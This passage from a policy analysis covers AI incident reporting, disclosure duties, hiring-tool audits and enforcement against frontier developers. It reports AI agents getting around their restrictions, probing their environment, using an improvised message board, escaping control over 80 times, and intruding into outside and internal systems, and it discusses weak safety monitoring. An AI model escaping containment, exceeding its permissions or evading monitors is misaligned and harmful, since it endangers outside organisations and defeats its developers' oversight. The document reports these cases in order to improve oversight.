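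OpenAI had a similar warning in late May, when a team saw agents getting around their restrictions. Agents may already have been doing harm outside the company that month, as Mission Local cites a Reuters report that ties OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website by autonomous agents. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report what the team saw only if it met every part of the deception test. A rule requiring companies to report any unauthorised internet access within 15 days would have made a report due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack.

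That report might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI had the same facts and did not act on them in time. But someone would have had to write it, and the company's leaders would probably have read it before it went to the state. State officials could also have asked whether other developers had seen the same behaviour.

Aviation's incident reporting system would need changes to work for AI. It receives around 100,000 reports a year from a large workforce, so NASA can hide who sent them. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a detailed account of an unusual incident might identify the company. Protection from penalties is also harder to justify for a company than for a pilot, because a pilot has little to gain from flying too low, while a developer can save money by testing models in a poorly secured environment. A reasonable compromise might protect individual engineers who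 report problems and let companies report minor events without penalty, but keep companies liable for harm to outsiders.

AI developers can count how often a problem occurs because they have logs of what their agents did. This is an advantage over aviation, where reports to NASA are voluntary and so cannot show how common a problem is. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved and found that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environment as training went on. If the company had been tracking how often this happened and reporting it every month, the rise could have been a warning.

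### How many reports are too many

One objection to near-miss reporting is that AI agents misbehave so often that it could overwhelm the state with reports. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a week, and the agent tries something it should not in one of every thousand. If each attempt required a report, the state would receive 1,000 reports a week from that developer alone. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take about 333 hours a week, which is the work of more than eight full-time staff. A serious report could easily go unread among hundreds of minor ones, such as those about agents that tried to open the wrong file.

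A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that legislators never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Excluding some incidents is sensible, but the current definition is far too narrow. Arnold and Llerena point out that if a law covers only deaths and enormous damage, the government will learn about most reportable incidents from the news anyway.

A middle option is to require reports only when an agent actually gets out of its environment or enters someone else's system. This would avoid most of the excess reports, which come from counting every *attempt* to break a rule. According to the Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each had 80 such incidents a year, the state would receive 400 reports, or about eight a week, which two or three people could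 read carefully.

Even a good definition takes time to settle. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report under it (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Because AI changes faster than that, Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have limited power to adjust definitions without a new statute.

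### Proposals for a better system

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much an event could change officials' understanding of the risks. An event would count if it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. The attack on Hugging Face meets all three criteria. They would combine this broad scope with light reporting requirements, and reserve demanding ones for the most serious events. Companies could report less urgent matters periodically, in aggregated and anonymised form.

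Their criteria would catch much more than SB 53 does, but they leave a lot to judgement. A company that wants to stay silent can always claim it expected what happened. A list of concrete triggers, such as any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, would be easier to enforce. The state could keep the broader test for events that nobody thought to list.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for what companies should do after they find an incident. Companies would log cases of agents clearly violating their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. This would make a large number of incidents manageable, because logging a case takes little effort and only a few cases need an in-depth investigation. The log would also preserve evidence about events that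 seem minor at first, as the message board did in May.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including the harm, its severity and the AI system involved. Countries can adapt the framework to their own laws. If California, New York and the EU all used it, officials could compare reports and see when the same failure had occurred in several places. Earlier OECD work distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly cause harm. Regulators could use the hazard category for near misses, which have no clear place in the state laws.

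A shared format would not make a company notice an incident sooner or decide to report it, and the OECD's framework sets no deadlines or penalties. A developer also could not answer the framework's 29 questions well in the first 72 hours, so it would work better for the full report that follows an initial notice. SB 53 already allows some coordination, because California can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule if the rule is at least as strict and the emergency office has formally approved it.

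OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack on Hugging Face (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). One proposed change, in a bill Bauer-Kahan introduced in December, would lower the catastrophic risk threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone would not have made the attack reportable, because nobody was hurt.

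## What users, buyers and affected people must be told

Employers, banks and insurers use AI every day to make decisions about people. Suppose an employer rejects a job applicant because a screening tool gave her a low score, and the tool's vendor built it on another company's general-purpose model. The employer can explain the score only if the vendor has explained the tool, and the vendor can fully explain the tool only if it knows something about the model. The employer's duty to disclose therefore depends on the vendor's, which depends on the model developer's.

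### From the model to the hiring tool

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own products. The documentation must cover the tasks the model is meant for, how to integrate it and what kinds of data it was trained on. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

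The duties that concern applicants more directly take effect much later. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, notes that providers of high-risk systems must explain the systems' capabilities and limitations to users. Employers must also tell applicants that they are using such a tool.

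These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The amendments postponed the rules for hiring tools to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, the Act entitles the vendor to documentation about the model, but does not entitle the employer to documentation about the tool or the applicant to know that a tool scored her. EU data protection law fills part of this gap by giving people some rights over fully automated decisions.

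### Notices and labels

The Omnibus left the Act's simpler notice requirements mostly on schedule. They have applied to AI systems of every risk class since 2 August 2026, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a customer service chatbot, unless this is obvious (FEDIL's *AI Act update*). A job applicant interviewed by a chatbot is therefore entitled to a notice now, while an applicant whose CV is scored by a tool in the background must wait until the end of 2027.

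The Act requires the provider of an AI system to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a format that software can detect. A deployer that publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest, must tell people that the content is artificial. The deployer does not have to disclose this for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

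Only the marking duty received an extension. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* explains that systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies do not have to mark content in circulation before August, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, though the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible.

If someone posts a fake video of a mayor without a visible label, a platform can still detect the hidden mark and warn viewers. But a missing mark does not prove that a video is real, because the video may come from a tool that does not mark its output.

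From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to AI. Under the same law, operators must also send the state's Attorney General an annual report. The Attorney General's office can add to the metrics the report must contain, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

### What the model learned from

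California and the EU both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to developers of generative AI available to the public in the state, including companies that substantially modify someone else's system. Unlike SB 53, it has no compute or revenue threshold. Developers must post a summary on their websites covering twelve subjects, including the sources or owners of their datasets, the datasets' approximate size, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material. xAI has challenged the law on constitutional grounds.

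The EU's version requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary using a template that the Commission released in July 2025. They must list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by how much content they took from each. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

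Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a model was trained on her books. AB 2013 allows the developer to state that its data includes copyrighted works without naming hers. The EU template requires a developer that scraped a million domains to list 100,000 of them, so she can check for sites that host her novels. A match would give her grounds to ask for a licence or consult a lawyer, although it would not prove that the model was trained on a particular book. The list will not help her if her work appears only on the other 900,000 domains.

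These summaries can also matter to rejected job applicants, because a vendor that builds a hiring tool on another company's model may know only what that company has published about the training data.

### Colorado's law, step by step

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before the older law had taken effect. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), although ordinary discrimination law still applies. It mostly requires disclosure and record-keeping and gives people a right to contest decisions. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

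The text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions in fields such as employment, housing, lending and education. For the rejected applicant, it would work like this:

1. The vendor tells the employer what the tool is for, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. The vendor also gives instructions for monitoring the tool and for human review.
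2. The employer notifies applicants before it uses the tool. A prominent public notice is enough, such as a link near the application form.
3. Within 30 days of rejecting the applicant, the employer explains in plain language what it decided and what role the tool played. It also tells her how to request details such as the tool's name, its developer and the sources of her personal data.
4. The applicant can have false personal data corrected and ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

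The employer must give the applicant details about the tool only "to the extent the deployer receives the necessary information" from the vendor. The vendor must describe the training data only "to the extent known", so the applicant may get a vague answer if the model's developer published a vague summary. Vendors and employers can both withhold trade secrets, but they must say that they are withholding information.

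If an employer ranks applicants with a general-purpose chatbot that nobody marketed or licensed for hiring, the chatbot's developer owes the employer no documentation. The employer would probably still have to notify applicants, but it could tell them little about how the ranking works.

The right to correction is also limited. The applicant can correct a wrong graduation date but not the score, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores. She can get human review only where that is "commercially reasonable", and an employer with 50,000 applicants may argue that it is not.

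The law gives both the vendor and the employer a reason to take the documentation seriously. In a discrimination case, the court divides fault between them, and the vendor is not liable under this law if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor had not intended, documented or marketed. An employer that ignores the instructions may therefore bear the blame alone. The same rule may tempt vendors to pad their documentation with warnings that protect only themselves.

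EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many likely users of these tools are exempt. For example, insurers that follow separate state rules count as compliant, and the law doesn't cover most decisions by health-care providers.

Businesses object to the timetable. The Attorney General must adopt detailed rules by 1 January, the day the law takes effect, but they were still in draft in late October. The draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), requires information to "flow between parties" when several companies contribute to a tool. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules come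 out. The state has promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this promise is not binding.

California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they require a fuller notice in advance, including how the company will make the decision if the person opts out. But they cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, so an employer can stay outside them by having someone who understands the scores review each one, with the authority to overrule it. Colorado's law also covers tools that assist a human decision, so employers have less room to decide that it does not apply to them.

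### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job candidates unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and a summary of the results is public. Employers must also notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

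The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although the employer may face a discrimination claim.

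The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes two failures of hiring tools, and an impact ratio would have caught only the first. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system in 2015 after finding that it excluded women. The system did so because it had learned from résumés that came mostly from men. In the second case, a video interview tool consistently gave the journalist Hilke Schellmann high scores while she read an irrelevant Wikipedia article aloud in German. If that tool gives men and women high scores at the same rate, its impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, and applicants can't tell from the published audit that the scores are meaningless.

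In the best-known study of compliance, *Null Compliance* (2024) by Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, which found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

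The study cannot show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override human conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview can decide that the law does not apply, without having to tell anyone.

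The 373 employers without a published audit could therefore include some that use no such tool, some that use one but consider it outside the law, and some that are breaking the law. Nobody can tell from the employers' websites which of these applies, or how many employers are complying. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

This is also why the unravelling argument fails here. It assumes buyers know that every developer has a safety score, so they can infer that a developer that does not disclose its score has a bad one. Job applicants do not know whether an employer has a tool. An employer with a poor impact ratio can give the score slightly less weight, stop publishing audits and look like an employer that reads every application by hand. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8 and suggest that employers' discretion may explain this.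 The tools may also have been fair by this measure, but nobody can tell without the missing audits.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The gap suggests that the city was missing many violations, though the Comptroller's staff could describe the 17 only as potential.

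According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, and applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them. People can't complain about a tool they don't know about, so a city that waits for complaints will miss the most secretive employers. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

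More inspections would help, but requiring every employer above a certain size to publish a statement would help more. The statement could link to an audit, declare that the employer uses no automated tool, or explain why the tool it uses is not covered. Anyone could then see which employers had not published one, and the city could penalise false statements.

### AI on layoff notices

New York State requires large employers to notify it before mass layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Employers that tick it must name the technology, according to the National Law Review.

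By February 2026, 162 employers had filed more than 750 notices in New York covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none had cited AI (Government Technology, *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*). The employers included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which have all discussed adopting AI tools (HR Grapevine, *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*, 2026). In December, Giella still reported no notice that cited AI (*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

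Giella, however, cites a nationwide count of 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. The count comes from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. The two figures cover different places and periods, but they differ greatly. If New York's employers had cited automation for even one in twenty of the 28,300 workers, the notices would have shown about 1,400 such workers.

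Neither figure is a reliable measure of how many jobs AI has replaced. A company may exaggerate the role of AI in public, because investors like to hear that it is becoming more efficient, and play it down on a government form to avoid criticism. Managers could also honestly disagree about whether automation contributed to the job cuts if sales fell and the company found that AI let it manage with 100 fewer people.

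The form covers every employer that files a notice, an improvement on Local Law 144, but an empty box could mean that automation played no part, that the employer was unsure or that it skipped the question. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". A compulsory yes or no answer, with a sentence of explanation, would be harder to avoid.

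Other states are adding similar questions. Connecticut's requirement took effect in October 2026. California's SB 951, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September, requires extra disclosures when AI or other automated technology *causes* a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Employers may have more room to stay silent under that wording than under New York's, which requires them to say whether automation contributed to the layoff.

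Layoff notices also miss jobs that disappear without a layoff, such as when a company stops replacing people who leave. In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). Governor Hochul had not yet signed the bill in late August (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

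### Who can understand the information, and who can act on it

These laws reach people with very different abilities to use what they learn:

| Recipient | What they receive | Can they understand it? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company building on a model | Technical documentation | Usually, if it has engineers | Add safeguards or choose another model |
| Person talking to a chatbot | Notice that it is AI | Yes | Leave, or ask for a human if there is one |
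| Rejected applicant in Colorado | Explanation of the decision | Mostly | Correct data and request a review, but not sue under this law |
| Job applicant in New York City | Summary of a bias audit | Often not without help | Apply elsewhere or complain to the city |
| Laid-off worker | Statement about the role of automation | Yes | Little, since the notice does not save the job |
| Regulator | What it requests or finds for itself | Yes, with technical staff | Investigate and seek penalties |

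Business customers are in the best position to get and understand information about an AI tool. An employer can refuse to buy a tool until the vendor answers its questions, and it can hire someone to interpret the answers. But its interests differ from those of applicants, because a tool that wrongly rejects good candidates does the employer little harm if enough good ones remain.

Job applicants usually know less about a hiring tool than the employer using it, though they care more about the decision. Many people ignore long disclosures, but an applicant who has just been rejected has a strong reason to read a short explanation. She may notice a mistake in her record that a regulator would probably miss. But she can't tell whether the tool rejects women more often than men, because she knows only her own result.

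A regulator could find that pattern by comparing thousands of results, but only if it asks for them. Colorado requires vendors and employers to keep records for at least three years but does not require them to file those records with the state. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. For the budget year in which it takes effect, the legislature gave the office $46,190, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

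## Checking the disclosures and enforcing the duties

A duty to publish is much easier to enforce than a duty to be truthful. Anyone can visit OpenAI's website to check whether it published a system card for GPT-6 Astra, but checking whether the card is accurate requires access to the model, the test records, or someone who worked on either.

SB 53 imposes both duties, and a large frontier developer can face a penalty for breaking either. But the statute gives no agency the power to inspect a model or to demand the records behind a report. Officials have to learn about inaccuracies by comparing a company's documents with each other, hearing from outside evaluators or employees, or using general legal powers to demand records.

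### Which false statements SB 53 bans

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they carry out their safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Section 22757.15 sets penalties only for large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 but does not face a fine under it.

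The good-faith exception is sensible because honest companies make mistakes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its report and retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anything it had written in those months that assumed the filters worked was wrong. If the law punished such errors, a company that found a gap would have a reason not to disclose it.

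A true statement can also mislead. In the public version of the same report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In Anthropic's defence, the private version also said that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The state would struggle to punish wording like this, particularly because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention the automation of AI research.

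Explanations are harder still to prove false. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints about the company by Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. One concerns a letter to Congress in which Anthropic described Claude's intrusions into other organisations' systems as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled it better. But a company can usually argue that it believed its explanation at the time. The ban will therefore work best against false claims about facts recorded in a company's files, such as whether it ran a test, and the state needs to see those files to prove the claims false.

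### Comparing a company's own documents

In September 2026, the Midas Project, the watchdog that also tracked the Seoul commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, using only public documents as evidence. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI says it will assess each new model and assign it risk tiers for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September do not mention the tiers, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

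OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. In its system cards, it rates models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

This reply is reasonable for cyberattacks, because Astra's Critical rating gives readers roughly the same information as a tier would. It is much weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that danger, and OpenAI had lost control of its agents two months before it released Astra.

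OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, or it may never have assigned them. If it never did, it seems to have broken its own framework, which SB 53 makes binding. If it kept them private, it still has to explain why they do not belong in the public summary of results that SB 53 requires. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but the Attorney General could find out by asking OpenAI for a short list of any tiers it assigned.

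A watchdog had already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported in February that OpenAI disputed the claim and said it had only clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. The Attorney General's department would not confirm or deny an investigation. Confidentiality protects an innocent company from suspicion, but it also keeps other developers from learning how the state interprets ambiguous promises.

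A small nonprofit can compare documents cheaply and without anyone's permission, but this can reveal only omissions and contradictions. If OpenAI had written "tier 2" next to every danger, the Midas Project would have had nothing to object to, even if every rating was wrong.

### Outside evaluators

Evaluators with access to private evidence can check whether a rating is right. In an October 2026 review for METR of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. However, they based this judgment mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

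Members of the public who read the report carefully would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. That does not show that Anthropic lied, and the company may have had good reasons to withhold the examples. But if METR had not seen them, nobody outside the company would have known the examples mattered. METR's view was also limited, because its reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, not the underlying data.

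METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen accounts they have not. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

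Outside review can also lead a company to correct its disclosures. In May, METR (2026) published a review finding that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match. This process took a few months and did not involve a regulator, but it depended on Anthropic's willingness to give METR access.

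The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a revenue figure against bank records using rules the whole profession accepts. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that AI companies do not yet make structured, standard claims about risk that anyone could verify in this way. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned during training to do well on it.

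Cotra's objection applies more to broad conclusions such as "the risk is low" than to claims about a company's procedures. An evaluator can check whether a company gave outside testers the 20 days it promised, or assigned the tiers in its framework, without a mature science of AI risk.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois will require outside checks of this kind, though SB 53 does not require any. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and whether it complies with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

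Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have suitable experience and access to all necessary materials, and must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). The law also sets requirements for publishing audit results, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. An Illinois auditor could therefore have asked OpenAI for its missing tiers and reported whether they existed, which METR can do only if a company invites it.

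The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audits as part of a shift from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to show that their procedures work. This is an improvement, but an auditor who checks for compliance does not have to decide whether a model is safe. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise the company, because it hires them and could choose someone else next year.

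A discussion draft of a federal bill would address that conflict by having the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has ordered its officials to study whether independent verification is feasible. The first Illinois audits are at least a year away, so nobody yet knows how strict the auditors will be.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that a published claim is false long before an auditor checks it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports certain concerns, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. Large frontier developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who reports through it monthly updates on the company's response.

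Section 1107 of California's Labor Code defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not mention contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

Suppose someone on the OpenAI team that saw agents using an improvised message board in May 2026 had wanted to warn the state. SB 53's whistleblower protections would not have covered her if her job was to keep training runs going and did not include managing risk. If she was a covered employee, she would have needed reasonable cause to believe either that the company had violated SB 53 or that its activities posed a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Agents that reached the internet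 without permission might not have seemed dangerous enough to meet the second condition.

Her protection would also have depended on whom she told. The protections cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or evaluators such as METR. These protections would not cover the people who told Mills, a reporter, about powerful unreleased models.

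Older California law protects employees in general if they tell the government about something they reasonably believe is illegal. So an engineer outside the risk team who reports a false statement in a system card may still have some protection. The narrow definition matters most when a company's conduct is dangerous but legal, and few binding safety rules apply to frontier AI.

Illinois also protects employees who raise AI safety concerns and requires confidential channels for reporting them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Such protection costs the state little, and an employee who comes forward can direct investigators to the document that matters among thousands. But employees who own valuable shares in their company, or who want to work for a competitor later, may stay silent even if the law protects them well.

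### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A government can demand records that a company doesn't volunteer. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI subpoenas about its agents' attacks, and on 16 November 2026 he sued the company. The suit accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation and failing to monitor its models, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

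OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, but the California Attorney General alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. He says its answers consisted of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. His complaint also alleges attacks on foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He warns that the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

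Even an incomplete answer to a subpoena revealed information that reporting under SB 53 probably would not have. The state had concluded that the attack on Hugging Face did not qualify as a critical safety incident, so most of the 80 cases presumably would not have qualified either.

The cover page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code that lets public bodies act against a public nuisance, a category that traditionally includes pollution and blocked roads. It does not cite SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled people by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments, and that its experiments endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

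SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for this case. It bans misleading statements only if they concern catastrophic risk or safety frameworks, and it excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can win by showing that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended. OpenAI's framework also covers internal models only "in some cases", which leaves the state few promises about internal testing to enforce. SB 53's enforcement section provides for fines, but Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works.

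SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. Disclosure also helps a state that sues under general law, because a company can be liable for deception only about things it has said. Requiring a company to publish more about its safeguards gives a court more statements to compare with the company's records.

Florida, which is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, has also sued OpenAI. Its June 2026 complaint relies on a consumer protection statute and claims such as negligence and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Florida Attorney General accuses the company of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Both suits were filed after the alleged harm, and courts may take years to decide them.

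### Federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also using its general powers. CBS News reported that the agency had sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

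The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can bind the company to an order and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

The European Commission has stronger powers, written specifically for AI. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. It can also fine a provider for answering a request with incorrect or misleading information. California's SB 53 has no equivalent, although a company that ignores a subpoena there can be taken to court.

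The Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI by mid-October how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report on 4 December. The companies may argue that the AI Act's research exemption exempts their internal tests from the Commission's oversight. If that argument succeeds, the Commission will be unable to use its powers, the strongest of any regulator's, on the models that caused most of the trouble.

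### How large the penalties are

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* That is about $128,000 a minute. The maximum penalties look like this at the same rate:

| Law | Maximum penalty | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
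| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | About 23 minutes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation | About 1 second |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with turnover of $17 billion a quarter, 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion.

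The total penalty can depend more on how many violations a court counts than on the maximum for each one. If the Midas Project is right and a court counted each of the three system cards as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. If the court instead counted four missing tiers on each card, the maximum would be $12 million, or about an hour and a half of Anthropic's revenue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the penalty for each violation is small, but courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled. At $2,500 each, misleading a million customers would lead to a penalty of $2.5 billion.

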